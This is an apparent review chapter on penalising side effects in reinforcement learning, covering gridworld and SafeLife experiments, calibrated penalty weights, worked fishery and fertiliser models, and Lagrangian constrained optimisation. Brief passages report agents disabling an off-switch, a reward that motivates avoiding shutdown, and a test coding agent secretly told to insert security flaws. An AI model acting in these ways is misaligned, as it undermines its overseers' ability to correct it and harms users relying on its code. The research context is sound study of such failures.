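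Both inaction baselines require a forecast of what would happen without the agent. In a gridworld, the simulator can compute this exactly. For a real bay, someone would have to know whether the cod would have recovered without fishing, which is hard even for cod researchers to determine.

Doing nothing also has to be safe. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it stops acting. Krakovna and colleagues add that on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, the agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car. An agent that runs the pumps on drained farmland below sea level has the same problem, because the land floods if the agent does nothing.

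### The gridworld experiments of 2018 and 2019

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in three gridworlds, with a simple learning agent that trained for 10,000 episodes. In the first, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a diner, and the agent can reach its goal with or without taking the dish away. The second is the vase on the belt. In the third, the agent has to move a box that blocks its way, and the shortest route pushes the box into a corner from which nothing can retrieve it. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the unwanted one. The three right-hand columns show the discounted form of relative reachability with each baseline:

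| Gridworld | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | good | 0 | good |
| Box | 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

In the first two gridworlds, the agent without a penalty already behaved well most of the time, and the wrong baseline caused the harm. The box gridworld is the only one that shows a penalty preventing damage. The simpler penalty, based on how hard it is to return to the baseline, failed there with every baseline because moving the box in any direction was irreversible and incurred the maximum penalty.

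For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best true performance, a score the agent never observed. The results therefore show that a suitable weight exists, but not how a designer without that score could find it.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals and λ = 0.67. An ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off-switch. AUP avoided the bad outcome in all five when the agent planned ahead with a perfect model of the world. Without a model, it failed the off-switch test because the shutdown came two steps later and a one-step comparison missed most of the effect. An earlier form of relative reachability, with an inaction baseline, failed two of the five. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass them all if it used AUP's baseline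 and penalty for gains, which would mean that most of the difference came from those two choices.

The agent never finished its task when the penalty weight, λ, was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced the value of every auxiliary goal to zero. The total loss equalled the sum used to scale the penalty, so the penalty came to λ. Finishing therefore earned 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

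### SafeLife: patterns that grow and spread

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid come alive or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns reward for building patterns in marked places or for clearing away red ones. Green patterns break easily and don't affect its reward. Some levels also contain *spawners*, which keep producing new yellow cells at random. Patterns grow and die without the agent, although the rules are not those of any real ecosystem.

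To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley ran each level with and without the agent, sampled 1,000 later states from each run, and measured how far living cells would have to move to turn one average pattern into the other. They also trained agents with a penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. In levels without spawners, λ = 1 gave a reasonable compromise, although the agents still did a lot of damage. Larger values pushed agents towards inaction. In levels with spawners, the meadow problem appeared in practice, as an agent would destroy the spawners rather than let them create new patterns.

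*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP on SafeLife, whose levels have billions of possible states. It used a single auxiliary goal that nobody designed. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to obtain that reward. For the remaining 3.9 million steps it trained on its task with the AUP penalty, and λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1 so that the agent could learn the task before side effects were heavily penalised.

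The comparison was with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | AUP's task reward against the unpenalised agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | higher |
| Clear red patterns | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

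Agents trained with a basic starting-state penalty did less damage than agents trained with AUP in the second and third tasks, but they earned less reward. With spawners, they usually earned no reward.

The 28% figure may overstate how well the method works. Turner and colleagues tuned their settings on that task, and in a separate set of runs on it, the same settings left just over half of the side effects and kept 98% of the reward. They also tested agents on the same levels used for training. When every episode used a new level, side effects tended to rise, although one version of AUP still reduced them without losing reward.

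The unpenalised agents earned less reward in two tasks because they hadn't learned the best policy, so these results don't show that preventing damage leaves task reward intact. Turner and colleagues suspect that the AUP term happened to work as reward shaping and sped up learning.

The agent was again sensitive to the penalty weight, λ. With a final λ of 0.5 it became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Adding auxiliary goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife four or eight goals worked worse than one, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why.

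### Objections and replies

The stepwise baseline was meant to stop agents from undoing their own good work, but it also removes the incentive to undo harm. Lindner and colleagues repeat an example in which an agent leaves the house to go shopping, and the wind from the open door will knock over a vase. With a stepwise baseline that looks ahead, the agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, and shutting the door afterwards doesn't cancel the penalty. On a farm, the agent would similarly get no credit for blocking a drain or replanting a hedge.

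*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a follow-up by Krakovna and others, rewards the agent for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. It permits all undoing, and protects the useful result by also rewarding the agent for every step on which the task stays complete. Lindner and colleagues object that this second reward may be large enough to outweigh new side effects, that it gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off, and that many tasks never reach a completed state. The last point applies to nearly all ecological management, such as running a fishery, because the work is ongoing. They suggest using a causal model that separates the means of a task, such as the open door, from its results, but admit that extending it to tasks without an end point is unsolved.

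Delayed effects are harder to penalise. The usual solution is to simulate the future after the action and after doing nothing, and to compare the two. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later steps, whereas Turner and colleagues' planning agents looked nine steps ahead. Both simulations assume that the agent does nothing after its current action. In Lindner and colleagues' example, an agent that jumps can't prepare its landing in the simulation. Likewise, an agent that ploughs in autumn would be penalised for the erosion of a bare field, even if it was going to sow a cover crop the next week. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead. That would take the cover crop into account, but predicting the effect of nitrate that takes ten years to reach a well would still require a ten-year groundwater model.

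AUP's penalty also depends on which auxiliary goals it uses. If the bog agent had only the "dry" goal, digging the drain would change that goal's value from 9 to 10, and the penalty would be 1/9 of the total. At λ = 0.67 this takes 0.07 off the reward, the same as lowering the sluice, so the irreversible choice would no longer be penalised more. Turner and colleagues answer that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together, which would explain why five random goals were enough in one gridworld and a single one worked in SafeLife. That is plausible for broken equipment or blocked paths, but much less so for a beetle. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options, and a harvesting machine loses none of its options when a beetle dies out. A designer could add goals that depend on beetles, but that would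 mean listing the beetles in advance.

A penalty on the size of a change also fails to distinguish harmless change from harmful change. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste it releases. If one reaction produces a small amount of toxic waste and another produces a larger amount of oxygen, the penalty favours the toxic one. Changing λ doesn't help, because a high value shuts the plant and any lower value leaves the preference in place. The penalty would also discourage the agent from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it could do so at no extra cost. Giving some changes more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback, makes sense, but it brings back the hand-built damage measure.

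For ecological uses this is probably the most serious of the objections, because so much change in a living system is harmless or welcome.

Small actions can also have large and unpredictable consequences. If walking across a field alters next month's weather, the world with the agent differs completely from the world without it, and every action counts as a major impact. The agent then does nothing, or λ has to be so low that the penalty fails to prevent real damage. Lindner and colleagues favour Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing the *probabilities* of outcomes with and without the agent, so that random variation largely cancels out, but they knew of no penalty that did this. SafeLife's scoring method comes close, but Wainwright and Eckersley used it to grade agents, not to train them.

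Some later work penalises only harmful changes. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty for an action's rate of harm relative to a reference action. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a paper on training language models to use software tools, still cites relative reachability, one of the older penalties, as earlier work on changes that nobody asked for.

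### Setting the weight from observed harm

Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of useful values may be very narrow, so lowering λ in fixed steps could skip it and take the agent from doing nothing to doing damage.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent is in use. Their penalty has the same form as AUP's, but the auxiliary values can come from any scoring function, such as a safety check or a smaller language model. At each step the agent picks the action with the highest value of its own score minus λ times the penalty. The system then observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

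new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

α is the average loss the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a harmful step (ℓ = 1) raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01, so λ stays steady on average when one step in ten does harm. λ resembles a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that an algorithm adjusts until a limit is met.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T steps, λ has changed by η times the total of (ℓ − α), so

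average loss = α + (final λ − initial λ) / (ηT)

The final λ can't grow without limit. Above some threshold λ*, the penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain, so it always takes the baseline action, which by assumption does no harm, and λ falls again. The weight can overshoot λ* by at most one adjustment, η. The average loss is therefore at most

α + ((λ* − initial λ)/η + 1) / T

This holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chose. But the bound can be loose early on. If λ* is 2, λ starts at 0, and α and η are both 0.1, the bound is 0.31 after 100 steps and about 0.102 after 10,000.

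The conditions are hard to meet in an ecosystem. There must be a baseline action that never causes a loss, every other action must get a penalty above zero, and someone must observe the loss after each step. Overman and Bayati show that a delay of up to D steps in observing the loss adds D/T to the bound. For an agent that makes weekly decisions and harms a well ten years later, D is 520, and the extra term would take 5,200 weeks, or a century, to fall to 0.1.

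The guarantee also covers only an average rate. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and a fish stock may collapse only once. Somebody must also decide what damage the loss measures, and the weight responds only to that damage, even if the auxiliary scores cover damage that nobody listed.

Overman and Bayati tested the calibration on language-model agents. In one test, a coding agent sometimes had secret instructions to insert a security flaw, and the loss was the deployment of a flawed solution. In two text adventure games, the loss was avoidable unethical behaviour. The table shows the measured rates, in per cent:

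| Test | Target 5 | Target 10 | Target 15 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 5.0 | 9.7 | 14.0 | 55.0 |
| *Hero of Kendrickstone* | 6.2 | 10.9 | 12.7 | 21.5 |
| *Pendragon Rising* | 6.1 | 8.2 | 12.0 | 30.0 |

The rates stayed fairly close to their targets, but the loss in task performance varied widely. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the agent with a 15% target scored about as much as the agent without a penalty. In *Pendragon Rising*, the agent with a 10% target scored 76% as much as the unpenalised agent. On the coding tasks, a 5% target cut the share of problems solved from 29.0% to 14.3%, little better than the 12.0% solved by always choosing the most cautious solution.

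They also compared a calibrated weight with a fixed one in a foraging world, a 10-by-12 grid with eight species. The agent crosses the grid to a goal and causes harm when it enters an occupied cell. Animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. With a fixed λ of 0.2, the agent caused harm on 22.5% of steps and earned a reward of 62. The calibrated agent caused harm on 22.9% of steps and earned 70, because it took more risks in winter and waited less.

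Overman and Bayati also ran each agent for 70 steps from identical starting conditions in each season, and counted the animals harmed:

| Season | Fixed weight | Calibrated weight |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | 88 | 61 |
| Winter | 19 | 55 |
| Both | 107 | 116 |

The calibrated agent did less harm in summer but slightly more in total. Two short runs are weak evidence, but the result fits the design of the loss, which recorded only whether a step harmed any animals, not how many.

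The foraging world is the closest of these experiments to an ecological test, but it did not test protection against unlisted damage, because its auxiliary goals listed all eight species. It is also far from a realistic ecological model. New animals appear at a rate that depends on temperature, not on how many are left, so the agent can't drive a population to collapse.

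## How does the penalty weight decide between collapse, sustained use and no use?

In the side-effect experiments, a small penalty weight had little effect and a large one stopped the agent from doing its task. A harvest problem simple enough to solve by hand shows exactly where those two limits lie and what they depend on.

### One stock, solved by hand

Take an invented fish stock that holds 100 tonnes when nobody fishes. Each year the agent harvests some of it and leaves e tonnes in the water. Before the next harvest, those e tonnes grow by

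g(e) = 0.05e(1 − e/100)

A small stock grows by almost 5% a year. Growth peaks at 1.25 tonnes a year when e is 50 and falls to zero at 100, where food and space run out. If the stock reaches zero, it never recovers. Each tonne harvested earns a task reward of 1, and the task reward deducts nothing for fishing.

The discount factor is γ = 1/(1 + δ), where δ is the *discount rate*. At δ = 0.10, a tonne caught next year is worth 0.91 of a tonne caught now. Every year, the agent also receives a penalty of λ for each tonne by which e falls short of 100.

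Suppose the agent leaves one more tonne in the water. It gives up 1 in task reward today but saves λ in penalty. Next year it can harvest that tonne plus the extra growth, g′(e), where g′ is the slope of g. At the best e, the loss equals the gain:

1 − λ = γ(1 + g′(e))

Multiplying by 1 + δ and rearranging gives

g′(e) = δ − λ(1 + δ)

For this stock, g′(e) = 0.05 − 0.001e, so

e = 1000 × (0.05 − δ + λ(1 + δ))

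If the result is below 0, the agent takes every fish, and if it is above 100, the agent takes none.

This formula doesn't depend on the year, so the agent aims for the same e every year. It makes one large catch at the start and then harvests only the yearly growth. Fisheries scientists call this policy *constant escapement*, and the agent trained in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* came close to it.

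Without a penalty, the rule is g′(e) = δ. *Optimal Management of Renewable Resources with Growing Demand and Stock Externalities* describes this as a capital-market rule, under which the stock's growth rate should equal the interest rate. When the interest rate is zero, the rule gives the largest catch that can continue for ever.

### Three thresholds

The table shows what the agent does at two discount rates, with stock and catch in tonnes:

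| λ | Stock kept at δ = 0.10 | Yearly catch | Stock kept at δ = 0.01 | Yearly catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 1.20 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 1.04 |
| 0.06 | 16 | 0.67 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.091 | 50 | 1.25 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 82 | 0.74 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.14 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

At δ = 0.10, the agent wipes out the stock at any penalty weight up to about 0.045. The yearly catch is highest at a weight of about 0.091, and from about 0.136 the agent doesn't fish at all. A designer who tried weights of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 would see the same collapse each time and might conclude that penalties don't work.

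The more patient agent (δ = 0.01) keeps 40 tonnes without any penalty. A weight of 0.01 is enough to bring it to the largest sustainable catch, and it stops fishing at weights of about 0.059 and above. The weight that gives the best yearly catch at δ = 0.10 ends all fishing at δ = 0.01, so a weight tuned for one value of δ can't be carried over to another.

The range of weights that leads to sustained use also depends on how fast the stock grows. If this stock grew by at most 1% a year instead of 5%, with δ still at 0.10, the agent would wipe it out at weights up to 0.082 and leave it untouched at weights of 0.100 or more. The designer therefore has to set the weight most precisely for slow-growing species, which are often the ones most in need of protection.

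The middle threshold is less sensitive to errors about the growth rate. The catch peaks where g′(e) = 0, which happens at λ = δ/(1 + δ), or 1 − γ. The growth rate doesn't appear in that expression, so a designer who misjudges how fast the fish breed will still leave a stock of 50 tonnes, provided growth peaks at half the full stock. This value of λ is also the multiplier if the designer instead sets a floor of 50 tonnes.

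### What protection costs on two clocks

How much the penalty reduces task reward depends on whether future catches are discounted. At a discount rate of δ = 0.10, an agent that takes everything earns 100 immediately. An agent that keeps 50 tonnes earns 50 immediately and then 1.25 a year forever, which has a present value of 1.25/0.10 = 12.5. Its total discounted task reward is 62.5.

| Policy | Discounted task reward | Total catch after 20 years | Total catch after 100 years |
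|---|---|---|---|
| Take everything | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Keep 16 tonnes | 91 | 97 | 151 |
| Keep 50 tonnes | 62.5 | 75 | 175 |

Keeping 50 tonnes reduces the agent's discounted task reward by 37.5%, and a longer run never makes up the difference. Without discounting, the total catch is 25% lower after 20 years, equal after 40 and 75% higher after 100. All these figures describe the same policy, so a reported loss of reward means little without the discount factor and the length of the run.

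Preventing extinction alone reduces the reward much less. Keeping a stock of 16 tonnes lowers the discounted reward by about 9%, but the model doesn't include bad years, which a real stock that small might not survive.

For the patient agent, moving from 40 tonnes to 50 lowers the discounted reward by less than 3%, from 180 to 175. The drop is small because the agent was already protecting most of what the penalty protects.

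### A penalty paid once

The thresholds also change if the damage measure does. Suppose the agent pays only in the year when it lowers the stock, at a rate of μ for each tonne lost, and gets no refund if the stock regrows. Leaving one more tonne now gives up 1 − μ today and brings in g′(e) every year from next year on, which is worth g′(e)/δ. The best e satisfies

g′(e) = δ(1 − μ)

At δ = 0.10, the agent now wipes out the stock when the penalty weight is 0.5 or lower, takes the largest sustainable catch at a weight of 1, and leaves the stock alone at 1.5 or higher.

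Each of these thresholds is 11 times the corresponding threshold for the yearly penalty. A tonne of fish permanently missing from the stock is penalised every year, and at this discount rate those penalties have a present value of 11λ. At δ = 0.01 the present value is 101λ. Both versions penalise a smaller fish stock, but a weight of 0.091 gives the best catch when the penalty is applied yearly and leads to extinction in the other version. A yearly weight of 1 would end all fishing.

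With a penalty weight of μ = 1, the agent keeps 50 tonnes at either discount rate. The penalty then equals the price of a tonne, so the agent gains nothing by running the stock down and does best by maximising growth. The effect of other weights depends on the discount rate. With μ = 0.5, the impatient agent leaves nothing and the patient one leaves 45 tonnes.

### Clark's result: when extinction pays

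The collapse at λ = 0 is a version of a well-known result by Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*. Clark shows that an owner with no competitors may still maximise profit by killing every animal. Overfishing therefore doesn't require competition, though people often blame it because another boat will catch any fish that one leaves behind. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, restates the finding that extinction is optimal at high discount rates when net benefits rise in proportion to the harvest.

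An owner who sells all 100 tonnes of fish and invests the money at 10% earns the value of 10 tonnes a year for ever, while a sustained catch can never exceed 1.25 tonnes a year. Clark applied this argument to the blue whale, whose population grows slowly compared with the return on other investments.

Clark's result also requires the price to exceed the cost of catching an animal even when hardly any are left, a condition Sinn (1982) emphasises in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*. Scattered fish get harder to find as they become rarer. Suppose that with e tonnes left, catching another costs 20/e, and a tonne sells for 1. Below 20 tonnes each catch loses money, so 20 tonnes survive even if the agent gives no weight to future reward. A simulator that leaves out search costs will therefore tend to overstate the penalty needed to prevent extinction. However, Sinn warns that schooling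 fish such as the Peruvian anchovy may stay easy to catch until the last one.

Cropper shows that the starting stock also matters when benefits don't rise in proportion to the harvest. If each extra tonne caught in a year is worth less than the one before, a very large catch in one season is less attractive. A discount rate above the species' maximum growth rate then leads to extinction if the stock starts small, but a stock that starts large may survive.

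Conservation can be optimal even if the discount rate exceeds the growth rate at every stock size, provided the stock itself is valuable enough. Olson and Roy (1996) proved this in *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production*. In their model, the yearly return depends on the stock as well as the catch, either because plentiful fish are cheaper to catch or because society values the species. An ecological penalty likewise gives value to fish left in the water. Substituting the reward from the worked example into their steady-state condition gives the formula for g′(e) above.

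The numerical example is less reassuring. The return is 10 per unit caught, minus a penalty that shrinks as the stock grows and never exceeds 1 a year. Harvesting a full stock earns 10. An extra unit of stock adds at most 37% to yearly growth. At a discount rate of 10%, the stock survives from any starting size. At 45%, only large stocks survive. At 47%, the optimal plan wipes out small and large stocks, and only those in between survive.

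The last case occurs because, in this example, a larger stock today makes it less valuable to leave fish for tomorrow. The optimal harvest from a large stock is so heavy that the remainder falls into the range where harvesting all of it is optimal. This can't happen in the worked example, because its penalty is the same for every missing tonne. With a curved penalty, a designer who tests only one starting stock could easily miss a collapse.

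### Optimal, sustainable and safe

The fish in the worked example decline smoothly, but many ecosystems can tip suddenly into a degraded state. In *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018) asked whether an agent that maximises its reward would avoid such tipping. They solved a small model exactly, without an ecological penalty.

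The environment is either prosperous or degraded. In the prosperous state, an agent that applies low pressure earns r_l and the environment stays prosperous. High pressure earns more, r_h, but each year it has a probability κ of causing a collapse, in which case the agent earns nothing. The agent also earns nothing while the environment is degraded. If the agent keeps the pressure low, the environment recovers with probability ρ each year.

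Barfuss and colleagues compared two policies. The *cautious* policy always applies low pressure. The *risky* policy applies high pressure while the environment is prosperous and low pressure after a collapse, until it recovers. Starting from the prosperous state, the cautious policy has a value of r_l per year, and the risky policy has a value of

r_h × (1 − κ)(1 − (1 − ρ)γ) / (1 − (1 − κ − ρ)γ)

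They judged each policy by three standards:

- It is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher value.
- It is *sustainable* if every state that it keeps visiting has a value of at least r_min, a minimum that people choose.
- It is *safe* if it ends up only in the prosperous state.

Every combination of the three occurs somewhere in the model. The cautious policy is always safe, but it isn't sustainable if r_l is below r_min, because people stay poor in an intact environment. The risky policy can count as sustainable even though it is never safe. When γ is high and recovery is likely, the degraded state has a fairly high value because the rewards after recovery count for more. Raising γ can therefore make a collapse look more acceptable. Barfuss and colleagues acknowledge that their definition resembles weak sustainability.

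The three standards can conflict even at γ = 1, where the agent doesn't discount. The formula then reduces to r_h(1 − κ)ρ/(κ + ρ), where κ is the yearly chance of collapse. With the illustrative values of ρ = 0.2 and r_l = 0.5 r_h, and with κ = 0.1, the risky policy earns 0.6 r_h, more than the cautious policy's 0.5 r_h, even though it leaves the environment degraded for a third of the time. At these values of ρ and r_l, the agent will choose the risky policy whenever κ is below one in seven.

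Barfuss and colleagues also varied all five parameters evenly between 0 and 1. In about 45% of cases, a policy met all three standards (optimal, sustainable and safe) or none of them. The most common conflict was a risky policy that was optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. These results depend on spreading the parameters evenly, so they don't show how often such conflicts arise in real ecosystems.

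For real systems, they made rough estimates of how long collapse and recovery take, with γ between 0.95 and 0.99:

| System | Time to collapse | Time to recover | Which policy is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 30 to 50 years | thousands of years | near the boundary between the two |
| Fisheries | about 20 years | about 50 years | unclear |
| Farmland | about 100 years | about 300 years | very likely risky |

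They describe this comparison as qualitative. The farmland result is still worrying, because a collapse a century away barely affects a discounted sum. In *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019) cite the 2018 findings as their reason for seeking policies that stay within set boundaries instead of maximising welfare.

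In the model, the penalty needed to make the cautious policy optimal depends heavily on how damage is measured. Suppose γ = 1, ρ = 0.2 and r_l is half of r_h, and the agent is penalised for every year in which the environment is degraded. At κ = 0.1, the cautious policy becomes optimal once the penalty exceeds 0.3 r_h. At κ = 0.01, the penalty has to exceed 9.3 r_h, because collapses are so rare that the agent seldom incurs it. If the agent is instead penalised each time it applies high pressure, the corresponding thresholds are 0.15 r_h and about 0.47 r_h. When collapse is rare, it is therefore much easier to choose a weight for the risky action than for the damage that follows.

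### Patience instead of a penalty

A lower discount rate also protects the fish, so a designer could raise γ instead of adding a penalty. In the worked example without a penalty, the agent keeps 50 − 1000δ tonnes, so the stock survives if γ is above about 0.952. The designer then doesn't have to choose a damage measure or decide how heavily to penalise missing fish. *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty* (2021) uses a similar task, in which an agent harvests nothing, a little or a lot from a renewable resource, and the best policy also depends on γ.

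Whether this is legitimate depends on what γ stands for. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that economists treat the discount factor as part of a person's preferences, while reinforcement-learning researchers often treat it as a setting to tune. *Why wait?* (2026) describes another common reading, in which γ is the chance that the interaction continues for another step. An agent with γ = 0.91 then plans as if fishing had a 9% chance of ending each year.

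If a designer picked 0.91 only because training went smoothly, the resulting extinction is an artefact, and raising γ is the right correction. But if the owner really can earn 10% elsewhere, an agent with a higher γ no longer maximises the owner's profit. An agent with γ = 0.99 keeps 40 tonnes, which is worth 72 to that owner instead of 100. Protection reduces the owner's profit under either method, but a penalty makes the loss explicit.

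A higher γ also makes learning slower. Discounting helps an algorithm settle on an answer because each full update of its value estimates multiplies the largest possible error by γ or less. After 50 updates, less than 1% of the original error can remain at γ = 0.91, but as much as 61% can remain at γ = 0.99. These are worst cases, but they help explain why designers don't simply set γ close to 1.

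Even an infinitely patient agent protects the fish only for future catch. As δ approaches zero, it keeps 50 tonnes and never more. If seabirds need 70 tonnes of fish in the water, a penalty can make the agent leave that much, but no value of γ can. An agent that manages several stocks also has only one discount factor, whereas penalty weights can differ between species. A species that grows by at most 1% a year survives only if γ is above 0.990, and that value affects every other decision the agent makes.

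Even a patient agent may wipe out a population that needs a minimum size to survive. Cropper proved that, at any positive discount rate, wiping out a stock is optimal if it is close enough to that minimum and catching the last animals is profitable. Suppose the minimum is 20 tonnes and the surplus above it grows by 5% a year. A surplus of 0.1 tonnes then takes about 94 years to reach 10 tonnes, while an agent that gives up on recovery can sell about 20 tonnes today. A more patient agent will wait longer, so fewer starting stocks are at risk, but some still are.

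A yearly penalty for missing fish can protect such a stock because it rewards the agent for the 20 tonnes already there as well as for a distant recovery. With a price of 1 and no fishing costs, leaving a tonne in the water forever avoids λ/(1 − γ) in discounted penalties. Once λ reaches 1 − γ, this amount is at least the price of the tonne, so the agent gains nothing by finishing off the stock.

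## Should protection be a penalty, a limit or a separate objective?

A penalty suits damage that someone can price, such as nitrate that costs a water company a known amount per kilogram to remove. A limit suits a stock that collapses below a certain level, because the designer only has to state the level and an algorithm can find the penalty weight. Separate objectives for task and ecology make most sense when people haven't agreed on a trade-off and want to see the options first. The three overlap in practice because most methods for enforcing limits or exploring trade-offs use penalties internally.

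### A limit that sets its own weight

Researchers usually express a limit as a *constrained Markov decision process*. It has the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, plus a damage measure d and a ceiling D. Let R(π) be the expected return of a policy π, and let C(π) be its expected total damage, usually discounted in the same way. The agent's problem is to

maximise R(π), subject to C(π) ≤ D

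The *Lagrangian method* turns the limit back into a penalty but lets an algorithm choose the weight. It looks for a balance point of

R(π) − λ(C(π) − D)

at which no other policy would raise this quantity and no other multiplier λ of zero or more would lower it. Training repeats three steps:

1. Improve the policy on the penalised reward r − λd.
2. Run the policy and measure its damage C.
3. Replace λ with λ + η(C − D), or with zero if that is negative.

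The step size η controls how fast the multiplier λ changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price that rises while damage exceeds the budget and can fall once the policy is safely below it. Overman and Bayati adjust their calibrated weight by the same rule, but while the agent is in use.

Take the invented wheat field again, where the agent switches from 100 kg of fertiliser to 50 kg once the weight passes about 1.7. Suppose the ceiling is 15 kg of nitrate a season, η is 0.1, and the agent picks its best option at each multiplier:

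| Season | λ | Fertiliser | Nitrate | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 kg | 30 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 100 kg | 30 | +1.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 50 kg | 12 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 50 kg | 12 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 50 kg | 12 | −0.3 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 50 kg | 12 | −0.3 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 50 kg | 12 | −0.3 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 100 kg | 30 | +1.5 |

From then on, the pattern of seasons 3 to 8 repeats. Five seasons at 12 kg and one at 30 kg average 15 kg, so the agent meets the limit on average but leaches twice that amount every sixth season.

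The method works more smoothly when the agent can adjust its behaviour by small amounts. In the harvest example, a floor of 50 tonnes gives a multiplier of δ/(1 + δ), which is 0.091 for the agent with a discount rate of δ = 0.10 and 0.0099 for the patient agent, with δ = 0.01. A designer can set the same floor for both agents, whereas weights chosen by hand would need to differ by a factor of nine. With a floor of 30 tonnes, the patient agent's multiplier would stay at zero, because that agent keeps 40 tonnes anyway.

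### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement. They write about deep learning in general, and none of their tests involves reinforcement learning or ecology, but most of their reasoning also applies to λd.

They show that sometimes no fixed weight produces the desired outcome. Their example minimises cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the solution is x ≈ 0.52. A fixed penalty changes the problem to minimising cos x + c sin x. For any c below 1, the best choice is x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit. For any c above 1, the best choice is x = 0, where sin x is 0, much further below the limit than necessary. No value of c gives 0.52, whereas in the harvest example slow growth still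 left a narrow range of useful weights.

Even when a good weight exists, finding it takes trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven runs to find a weight that made a neural network use about half of its parameters. In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for the Lagrangian method, 15 came that close. The Lagrangian method reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for the fixed penalty closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a suitable weight, so the test shows only that the Lagrangian method is easier to tune.

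Their remaining argument is about accountability. Cutting λ from 20 to 2 can pass for routine tuning, but anyone can see that raising a nitrate ceiling from 15 kg to 25 kg weakens the requirement. Anyone with a measurement can also check whether the agent stays under the ceiling. I think this is the most important argument for ecological uses, where the people affected rarely take part in training the agent.

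A limit has its own drawbacks, though. The designer has to know where to put it. If a fish stock collapses at 60 tonnes and the floor is 50, an agent that fishes down to the floor will cause a collapse. An agent under a limit will use the whole allowance whenever that increases its reward, even slightly. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may fit better when there is no clear threshold. A designer can also combine a limit with a small penalty for damage within the limit.

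A limit may also be impossible to meet. If even an unfertilised field leaches 5 kg, a limit of 4 kg makes the multiplier grow without end. Ramirez and colleagues point out that this growth at least lets the designer see the problem, whereas with a fixed penalty the limit would be exceeded without such a sign.

### When the multiplier won't settle

The Lagrangian method replaces the choice of λ with the choice of a step size, η, and a poor choice can prevent the algorithm from settling as well as slow it down. In the harvest example at δ = 0.10, raising λ by 0.01 makes the agent keep another 11 tonnes. Suppose the floor is 50 tonnes, λ starts at zero, and the agent learns the best policy from scratch after each update. With η = 0.001, successive policies keep 0, 5, 54.5 and 49.6 tonnes, and soon settle at 50. With η = 0.002, the swings grow until the policies alternate between catching every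 fish and catching none, although the average kept is still 50 tonnes.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace a related problem to the formula. For a fixed policy, R − λ(C − D) is linear in λ, so the exact best response for the multiplier λ is zero when damage is below the ceiling and the largest permitted value when damage is above it. Engineers call this *bang-bang* control, as in a heater that is always either off or at full power. Yu and colleagues changed the objective so that the multiplier can take intermediate values, and their agents kept mean cost within budget in all six test settings.

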